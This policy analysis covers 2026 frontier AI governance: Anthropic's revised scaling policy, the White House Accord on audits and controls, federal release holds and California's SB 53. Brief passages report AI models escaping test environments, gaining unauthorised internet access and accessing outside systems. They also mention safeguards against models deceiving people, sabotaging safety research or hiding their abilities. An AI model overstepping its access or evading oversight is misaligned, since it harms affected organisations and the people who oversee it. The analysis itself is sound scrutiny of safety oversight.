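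These counts record whether an element is present, but the wording of those elements varies a lot. Meta writes that it "will stop development" if it can't mitigate a critical risk. xAI's numerical thresholds are more precise than most, but the company says only that it "may utilize" them. Companies also use different criteria in their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, while Google DeepMind asks whether the help adds to expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

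### From "we commit to pause" to "we cannot commit"

In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that its scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. It expected the constraints on its next level of models to be "difficult, binding". In a footnote, it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. Anthropic described the pause commitment a little more softly in its announcement, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

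Even this first version had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how the clause was broadened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In version 2.2 this clause was in footnote 17, attached to a sentence about how the policy could change, while the main text still read "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

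Anthropic had already weakened its policy in smaller ways. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring the security standard to cover theft by sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and divided the old commitments in two. The first part lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, including security strong enough to resist theft by most states. Anthropic wrote of these industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it no longer promised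 to pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable.

Some conditional promises to delay remain, and they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
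- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. In an April revision, it made explicit that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, as any company can. The latest revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) listed no newer one when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

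### Risk Reports and the conditions for outside review

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with more disclosure. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Each report must estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

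Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's officers, board or Trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and can publish criticism, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

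Anthropic counts a model as highly capable when it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which it has had great trouble defining. In version 2.2 of its policy, the lower of two thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but recorded in its log of updates that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a much higher one, at which a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one. By July the definition required that Anthropic observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, that the automation of research plausibly account for much of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to speed up further.

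METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic invited this review, which suggests it wanted more than praise, and the disagreement is public. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers can't check most of the grounds for METR's disagreement.

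### The policy before and after, clause by clause

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Profile | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Pause training until the security standard is in place | [-,p,-] | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | [-,-,-] |
| Safeguards against weapons misuse | ASL-3 once a model crosses the threshold | [-,p,-] | Keep ASL-3 protections or better, whatever rivals do | [-,p,-] |
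| Security against theft by states | "Required" at the highest research threshold, with no list of controls | [-,-,-] | Recommended to the whole industry | [-,-,-] |
| Reporting | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | [-,p,-] | A report every three to six months, with listed contents | [-,P,-] |
| Outside review of risk decisions | Anthropic "may" ask experts first | [-,-,-] | Compulsory in narrow conditions, or at the Trust's request | [-,p,d] |
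| Amendment | Board approves after consulting the Trust | [-,P,-] | The same | [-,P,-] |

The main loss in Anthropic's revised policy was in stringency, which the profiles don't measure. The old text started from demanding safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, while the new text starts from modest ones that it raises if rivals are careful or far behind. Someone who read only the profiles might conclude that the policy had become stronger, because reporting became more precise, outside review gained some delegation, and only the pause clause lost a letter. Obligation is low in every row because "we will pause" never had legal force.

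### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

When Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its policy, it said the old version had partly worked. It said it had built better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests to comply with the policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. The filters are probably a real change in behaviour, though the claim that the policy caused them relies on Anthropic's own account.

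Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that some safeguards it had envisaged for later levels might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

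The science of testing was also not good enough to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished.

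Williams and Freund report a further justification, which is that the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it means very costly safeguards or a halt. This is a good objection to the old design, but removing the penalty is only one remedy. Another is to let someone else make the declaration, which would have meant more delegation.

Later events fit the incentive argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share prospectus that Anthropic amended on 10 November 2026, in which the company determined that "we have met this threshold" for automated research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, not those it had. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model had probably not crossed the threshold. When Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, doing so no longer required a halt. But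 the company was also about to sell shares, and securities law gave it a separate reason to be candid.

Anthropic's rewrite of its pause commitment did not breach the policy's terms, which had always allowed for amendment. Anthropic didn't need the escape clause either, since it changed the text before reaching the levels where the clause would have mattered. But people had relied on the promise because it seemed likely to hold under competitive pressure, and Anthropic cited that same pressure when it withdrew the promise, an argument close to the one it had rejected in 2023. Williams and Freund note that many readers took the pause for a binding commitment and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The criticism seems fair to me as a matter of trust, even if the reasons for the change were good.

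Williams and Freund first viewed Anthropic's revision of its pause commitment negatively but ended up mildly positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing an alarming Risk Report will not cause the scandal that breaking the commitment would have. They also fear that other companies will copy the retreat from pausing but not the disclosure, and they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Still, they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise to pause that they doubted Anthropic would ever have kept.

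Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that OpenAI had delayed training in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic presented its delay as voluntary, so it could also have ended it at will. The episode weakens the assumption that competition rules out any pause, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning. But six weeks is short, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

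### What precise wording achieved

The revision of the pause commitment resembles a smaller change to Anthropic's testing schedule. The company's first policy called for tests at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. The exact interval made the breach undeniable, even for the company itself. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, and one lesson it drew was that it needed more flexibility.

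Anthropic's pause commitment was clear, so the company could abandon it only by deleting it, and anyone could compare the old and new versions. Anthropic kept every version online with a log of changes. Vaguer clauses would have been easier to weaken without attracting notice. Anthropic had never specified its ASL-4 safeguards, and it acknowledged that it could have defined the higher levels in a way that made compliance easy. It rejected that option as contrary to the policy's intent. Another company might have chosen it, and outsiders would have had little basis for objecting.

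Precision made the change visible, but it gave nobody the power to prevent it. Because the change was visible, Anthropic seems to have lost some trust among safety researchers, but little among investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the company's share offering in November raised more than $81 billion, a day after critics published a statement against it. The statement has gathered over 1,000 signatures.

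Anthropic now sets precise terms mostly for goals that it expressly calls non-binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record one such goal, which was to have an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. An outsider can easily check the date but has to take the result largely on trust.

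### Competitors' conduct in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let their safeguards depend partly on what rivals do. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind had gone further in version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

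OpenAI's clause is the most precise of these. It has a trigger, a duty to announce and a minimum level of safeguards, although that minimum falls if the least careful rival weakens its own safeguards. Google DeepMind's warning has no trigger or minimum, and Anthropic's 2026 division between plans and recommendations is closer to that warning than to OpenAI's clause.

Conditional promises can work well if each company can see what the others do, because a company that knows its restraint will be matched has less reason to race. These companies can't see what their rivals do, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. Each company also decides for itself whether its rivals have been careless, which makes the condition as easy to invoke as a self-judged escape clause in an arms control treaty.

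### How a voluntary policy can acquire legal force

A company that publishes a safety policy makes statements to customers, investors and the public. Under American law, it can face consequences if those statements are false, even if it made them voluntarily.

Deception law is the most developed route. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It built much of American privacy enforcement on this power by holding companies to their own privacy policies. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises. The resulting order bound the company for twenty years and required regular outside assessments, so Facebook's voluntary statements had led to a commitment with high obligation and substantial delegation. In 2019 Facebook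 agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

The FTC is now using the same power to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Although a subpoena is not an accusation, it can bring out internal test records that readers of a Risk Report will never see, and outsiders can rarely establish a breach without such records.

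Dropping the pause commitment would probably not count as deception. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one. A safety policy has no obvious equivalent of that data, so a company that announces a change before acting on it is fairly safe. Factual claims carry more risk, such as a claim that the company ran a test or has a safeguard in place. Anthropic's rewrite removed promises about the future, which are hard to enforce, and added long reports full of factual claims, which the FTC can check.

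Securities law protects investors in a similar way. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for important false statements in its registration documents, even if it made them honestly. When Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had met its research threshold, it took on a legal risk that didn't depend on the safety policy. Precision matters here too, because courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague ideals. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over the company's code of ethics, which the court treated as aspirational. Investors also recover only their own financial losses, and a reckless decision may raise the share price for years.

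Negligence law covers people who bought nothing from the company. Someone harmed by a model could cite common industry practice, as well as the developer's own policy, as evidence of which precautions the developer thought necessary. American courts usually admit such evidence without treating the policy as the legal standard, because that would penalize companies for setting themselves stricter rules than the law requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should be liable when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that complying with a safety statute should not shield them. Mowshowitz agrees but considers liability insufficient on its own. It would fall short in a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed anything the company could pay.

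A company can reduce its exposure under all of these laws by promising less. A legislature can limit that option by requiring companies to publish a policy and follow it. California has done this in the statute at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

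## The 2026 White House Accord and federal holds on model releases

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no equivalent of California's statute, although several bills were pending. Without such a law, the White House restricted the release of particular models in June, and in September it reached a voluntary agreement with six companies on safety controls and audits.

### The Accord and its signatories

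President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a lunch at the White House on 29 September. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, and Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term that same day. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

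Several of these companies had recently admitted that their models had got into outsiders' computers. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

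1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
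3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and contains no mechanism for holding a company liable for a breach. Its last paragraph states that the four steps could become law "over time".

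The companies largely wrote these terms themselves. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Zuckerberg, who began working on it during a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. He then circulated a draft, which Huang and administration officials helped shape, according to press reports collected in *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Microsoft's absence matters more than most because it develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta did sign the Accord, though they stayed out of the Paris Call six weeks later.

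Trump called the Accord "morally binding" at a press conference before he posted the text online (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). The phrase fairly describes a commitment with low obligation. A company that breaks the Accord may face criticism, and a French lawyer, Eric Barbry, told AFP that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when demands for regulation are growing. But Barbry also asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, which the text does not specify.

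In September the Accord rated [-,-,-], meaning low on obligation, precision and delegation. Some of its terms are clear enough, such as the requirement that a board have a committee for this purpose. But the Accord set no dates, so a company that had done nothing could always reply that it was still getting ready, and nobody could have established a breach. The low rating for delegation is less obvious, because the Accord requires an outside auditor. That rating depends on what the auditor may do.

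### The December deadlines

On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then published a set of dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. Set beside the September text, they leave a good deal open:

| Subject | September text | December deadline | Still open |
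| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size, powers and independence from product staff |
| External auditor | "Independent" auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Qualifications, scope, and when the audit must finish |
| Roadmap | None | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026 | How soon the controls themselves must work |
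| Control standards | "Robust internal controls" | Minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is |
| Board review | Independent committee receives reports | "Will aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

These dates raised the Accord's precision to moderate, so by December its profile was [-,p,-]. If a company has no external auditor on 1 January, it will have missed a date it accepted. The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks was similar, but it required companies to publish a document that anyone could look for. Of the five new deadlines, only the one for the roadmap requires a public announcement. A company can form a team, hire an auditor and adopt internal standards without showing any of them to outsiders, who would then have to rely on its word.

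The wording is also weakest on how compliance would be judged. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by the end of January, so a company could miss that date without breaking the commitment.

The deadlines also allow a company's board committee to hold its first review before the audit is finished and before the minimum standards have been in force for a day. A company that used all the time available would hire its auditor on 31 December and adopt the standards on 31 January, the date by which the committee should have met. The committee could check that the company had hired people and written documents, but it could learn little about whether the controls work.

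Even if all six companies meet every deadline, this will be weak evidence that the Accord changed their behaviour. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, as they had in 2023. An external audit at a company that had never allowed one would be much stronger evidence than a new contract with an existing evaluator.

### An auditor chosen by the company

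The company chooses and pays its auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, since a firm that reports serious failings may not get next year's contract. An audit can be lenient even if every statement in the report is true. The company can interview several firms and pick the one with the least demanding methods, or agree on a scope that leaves out its riskiest activities.

Frontier AI makes this worse in two ways. The company holds the models, the computers that run them and the internal records, so an auditor can examine only what the company provides and, as METR found with Anthropic, publish only what the company allows. There is also no agreed standard to audit against. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that someone else wrote. Under the December terms, an AI auditor would apparently compare a company's controls with "minimum internal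 standards" that the company itself adopted. If a company's standard requires one test for hacking ability before release, an auditor can truthfully report that the company ran it, even if the test was poor.

The auditors' findings go to the company's own board. Zuckerberg told reporters that every signatory's board would review the auditors' reports independently (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). The published terms do not require a company to give the reports to the government or the public. The protection a board committee offers depends on the company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace the directors, including the independent ones.

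After a bad report, the company is supposed to fix the problem, and the committee is supposed to make sure it does. The Accord doesn't require the company to delay a release or stop using the model in the meantime. The committee may still have some legal effect, because directors who ignore serious warnings can be held liable in shareholder suits. In 2019, for example, Delaware's highest court let a suit proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, who allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. An auditor's written warning to a board committee would be useful evidence in such a suit. But these suits are hard to win, and any damages normally go to the company.

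Delegation therefore stayed low in December. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, confidential monitoring is one level below monitoring with publicity, and the line between low and moderate delegation falls roughly between the two. If the companies agreed to publish their auditors' main findings, delegation would rise to moderate without anyone gaining new enforcement powers. The government's task force might one day become a stronger third party. In September, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". But in December the task force helped set dates, and the statement gave it no power to inspect companies or decide whether they had complied.

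Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticised the audit clause a month before the new deadlines. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore satisfy the same clause with assessments of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, a firm accepts a narrow scope and writes a favourable report on controls it had helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent checks on assessors' work, and reports that make clear what the assessor did not examine.

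Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would probably gain business from such requirements. Accreditation could also shut out small research groups that know a lot about dangerous capabilities but little about formal auditing. Desai partly allows for this by writing that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. Schellman's commercial interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the text. The signatories could reasonably say that nobody yet knows what a good frontier AI audit looks like, and that fixing qualifications too early would entrench bad methods. That would justify leaving the methods open, but not saying nothing about conflicts of interest, which other kinds of auditors have dealt with for decades. The December statement set a date for hiring an auditor and left all of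 Desai's questions unanswered.

Auditors have less incentive to be lenient if someone other than the developer makes some of the appointments. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes such a plan. It was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns for binding federal rules. ARI wants government examiners to do all the work at first, because no healthy market of private auditors exists yet. If enough accredited auditors later appeared, each developer would choose one for each area of risk and the government would assign a second. A lenient auditor would then risk being contradicted by one who owed the developer nothing. The government would also inspect the auditors, as a public board already inspects the accountants who audit American listed companies. Those companies also choose and pay their accountants, so an audit paid for by the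 client can still be sound if somebody supervises the auditor, which nobody does under the Accord.

### The restrictions of summer 2026

On the day he signed the Accord, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Three months earlier, in June, his administration had placed export controls on Anthropic's best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available.

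The administration handled OpenAI less formally. It asked the company to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Forlini writes that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the model came out on 9 July. On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before release.

The restriction on Anthropic was based on export control law. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the executive branch restrict exports for national security or foreign policy reasons, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Export controls don't normally prohibit domestic sales, but American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company with foreign employees and customers around the world can't easily run a service for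 Americans only, which is probably why the controls took the models off the market entirely. It is debatable whether the statute reaches this far, because a person who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights, which stay on the company's servers.

The request to OpenAI was legally different because OpenAI could refuse it. But OpenAI could see from Anthropic's case what the government could do without a company's consent.

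The export controls rate [O,-,D]. They bound Anthropic, and the government had full authority to apply and enforce them. The dash means that the grounds for imposing them were imprecise. Anthropic knew which models it couldn't release, but no developer could have worked out in advance what level of ability or what security weakness would trigger a restriction. The competition rules of the original European Economic Community had the same rating, but they gradually became clearer because the authorities gave reasons for their decisions and a court reviewed them. Later developers can learn very little from a decision if its grounds stay secret.

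In August the administration began to make its reviews more systematic. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others at the White House on 4 August to discuss a framework for evaluating models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and that the government decided not to publish it, which annoyed smaller developers. Outsiders can't judge the framework's precision because they can't read it. It may be quite exact for the companies that attended, but a smaller company that wasn't there would have to guess what it says.

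### What the restrictions achieved and what they cost

The restrictions visibly changed Anthropic's behaviour. The company withdrew two of its most valuable models and brought them back after security work with the government. It very probably would not have withdrawn them at that moment without the restrictions. No pledge to a government has had such a clear effect on a release. The evidence that the delay made anyone safer is much weaker, because the government hasn't published what was wrong with the models or how it judged that the problem was solved.

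Holding back a release also does nothing about risks that arise before release. The incidents that led to the Accord happened while companies were testing models, and an unreleased model that escapes from a test can do damage too. The Accord is better designed for these risks because its controls are meant to apply during training as well as deployment.

The first problem was unpredictability. A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't build a model to meet them or tell customers when a product will be available. ARI called the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", and later wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Under a published licensing system, applicants would at least know what to submit and how long to wait. Uncertainty can make companies more careful, but it can also lead them to spend their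 effort on good relations with officials, which is easier for large companies than small ones.

The loss of accountability may be greater. Congress exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the usual public notice and comment requirements and from ordinary judicial review. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but it usually can't ask a court whether the agency's decision was reasonable. Politics makes these limits more serious. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and his company, Anthropic, was the one that faced formal controls. This does not show that the government acted for political reasons, since security concerns would explain the same events. But without published criteria, it would be hard to prove or disprove that Anthropic was treated unfairly.

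Officials have reason to keep some discretion, because they may find a danger that no earlier rule anticipated. They also have reason to keep the exact tests secret, since publishing them could help companies train models to pass them or show attackers where to look. But neither reason requires secrecy about who may stop a release, on what general grounds and for how long. Under ARI's blueprint, named senior officials could halt a release at once, so the government could still act as fast as it did in June. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

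The government kept its power to restrict releases after the six companies signed the Accord, so they may take the Accord's deadlines more seriously than its [-,p,-] classification suggests. But no published rule links that power to the Accord. A company with an excellent audit has no assurance that the government will let it release its next model, and the officials who could stop a release may never see a bad audit.

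## California's SB 53 and the duty to follow a self-written framework

In the summer of 2026, the federal government could stop a release but had published no rule about when it would. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, sets out its requirements publicly but gives no official the power to stop a release. Its central requirement is that a large developer follow the safety policy it has written for itself, which the law calls a framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the statute as an attempt to turn voluntary company commitments into accountability that outsiders can monitor and enforce.

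### What the law requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text of SB 53, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

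| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write, publish and follow a framework | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | Before or at release | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
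| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same office; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; for large ones, also about compliance with the framework | At all times | |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, and the security of unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum for any of them. For example, the framework must cover the use of outside assessors, but a company that seldom uses them can say so there.

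SB 53's rule on transparency reports would have settled most of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer has to publish the report by the time it makes a model available to others, whatever label it puts on the model, unless those others get access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model.

If a large developer breaks any of these duties, only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they have duties too. Even for large developers, the penalty is small. Anthropic's share offering in November raised more than 80,000 times the maximum fine for one violation.

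### A binding duty to follow a text the company can change

| Element | Profile | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to follow the framework | [O,p,D] | Unconditional; a court decides; only as exact as the framework |
| The framework's content | [-,p,-] | The developer writes it and may change it |
| Transparency report | [O,P,D] | Fixed deadline and list of contents |
| Incident reporting | [O,p,D] | Exact deadlines; one part of the definition is open to argument |

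The duty to follow the framework has no escape clause, so obligation is high. But the developer controls what it is obliged to do. It can strengthen or weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the justification does not have to convince anyone. A company could therefore lawfully drop a promise to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Companies can also choose which promises to make legally binding. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

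The 30-day publication window leaves another gap. Suppose a company changes its framework on Monday, releases a model on Tuesday that the old version would have prohibited, and publishes the new version three weeks later. A court might well hold the company to the version that was public on Tuesday, but the statute's text doesn't settle which version applies.

There is a reasonable argument for letting companies write their own rules. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so a law that requires disclosure can produce the information later rules will need.

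Delegation gets a capital D because the courts' decisions are binding, but monitoring is much weaker. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries written by the company, keeps them confidential, and has no power under the act to inspect a laboratory or order an audit. The statute's text supports the objection in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

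SB 53 has no inspectors, and whistleblowers come closest to filling that role. Developers may not retaliate when employees responsible for managing critical safety risks tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to Nolan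 (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that the model lacked this autonomy, but relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement because it had no definitive way to measure it.

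One disagreement was about what the framework meant, and a court could settle it largely by reading the document. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The other disagreement was about how capable the model was of autonomous work. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for such work, so OpenAI could be right about the wording and still have broken the rule. OpenAI holds most of the evidence about the model's capabilities.

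Ambiguity would help OpenAI in court against a charge of misleading the public, because SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The act has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives a judge some reason to resist a reading that favours the company that wrote the framework. In contract law, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule, and would be a stronger law with one. As the law stands, it is harder to prove that a company broke its framework if the framework is vague.

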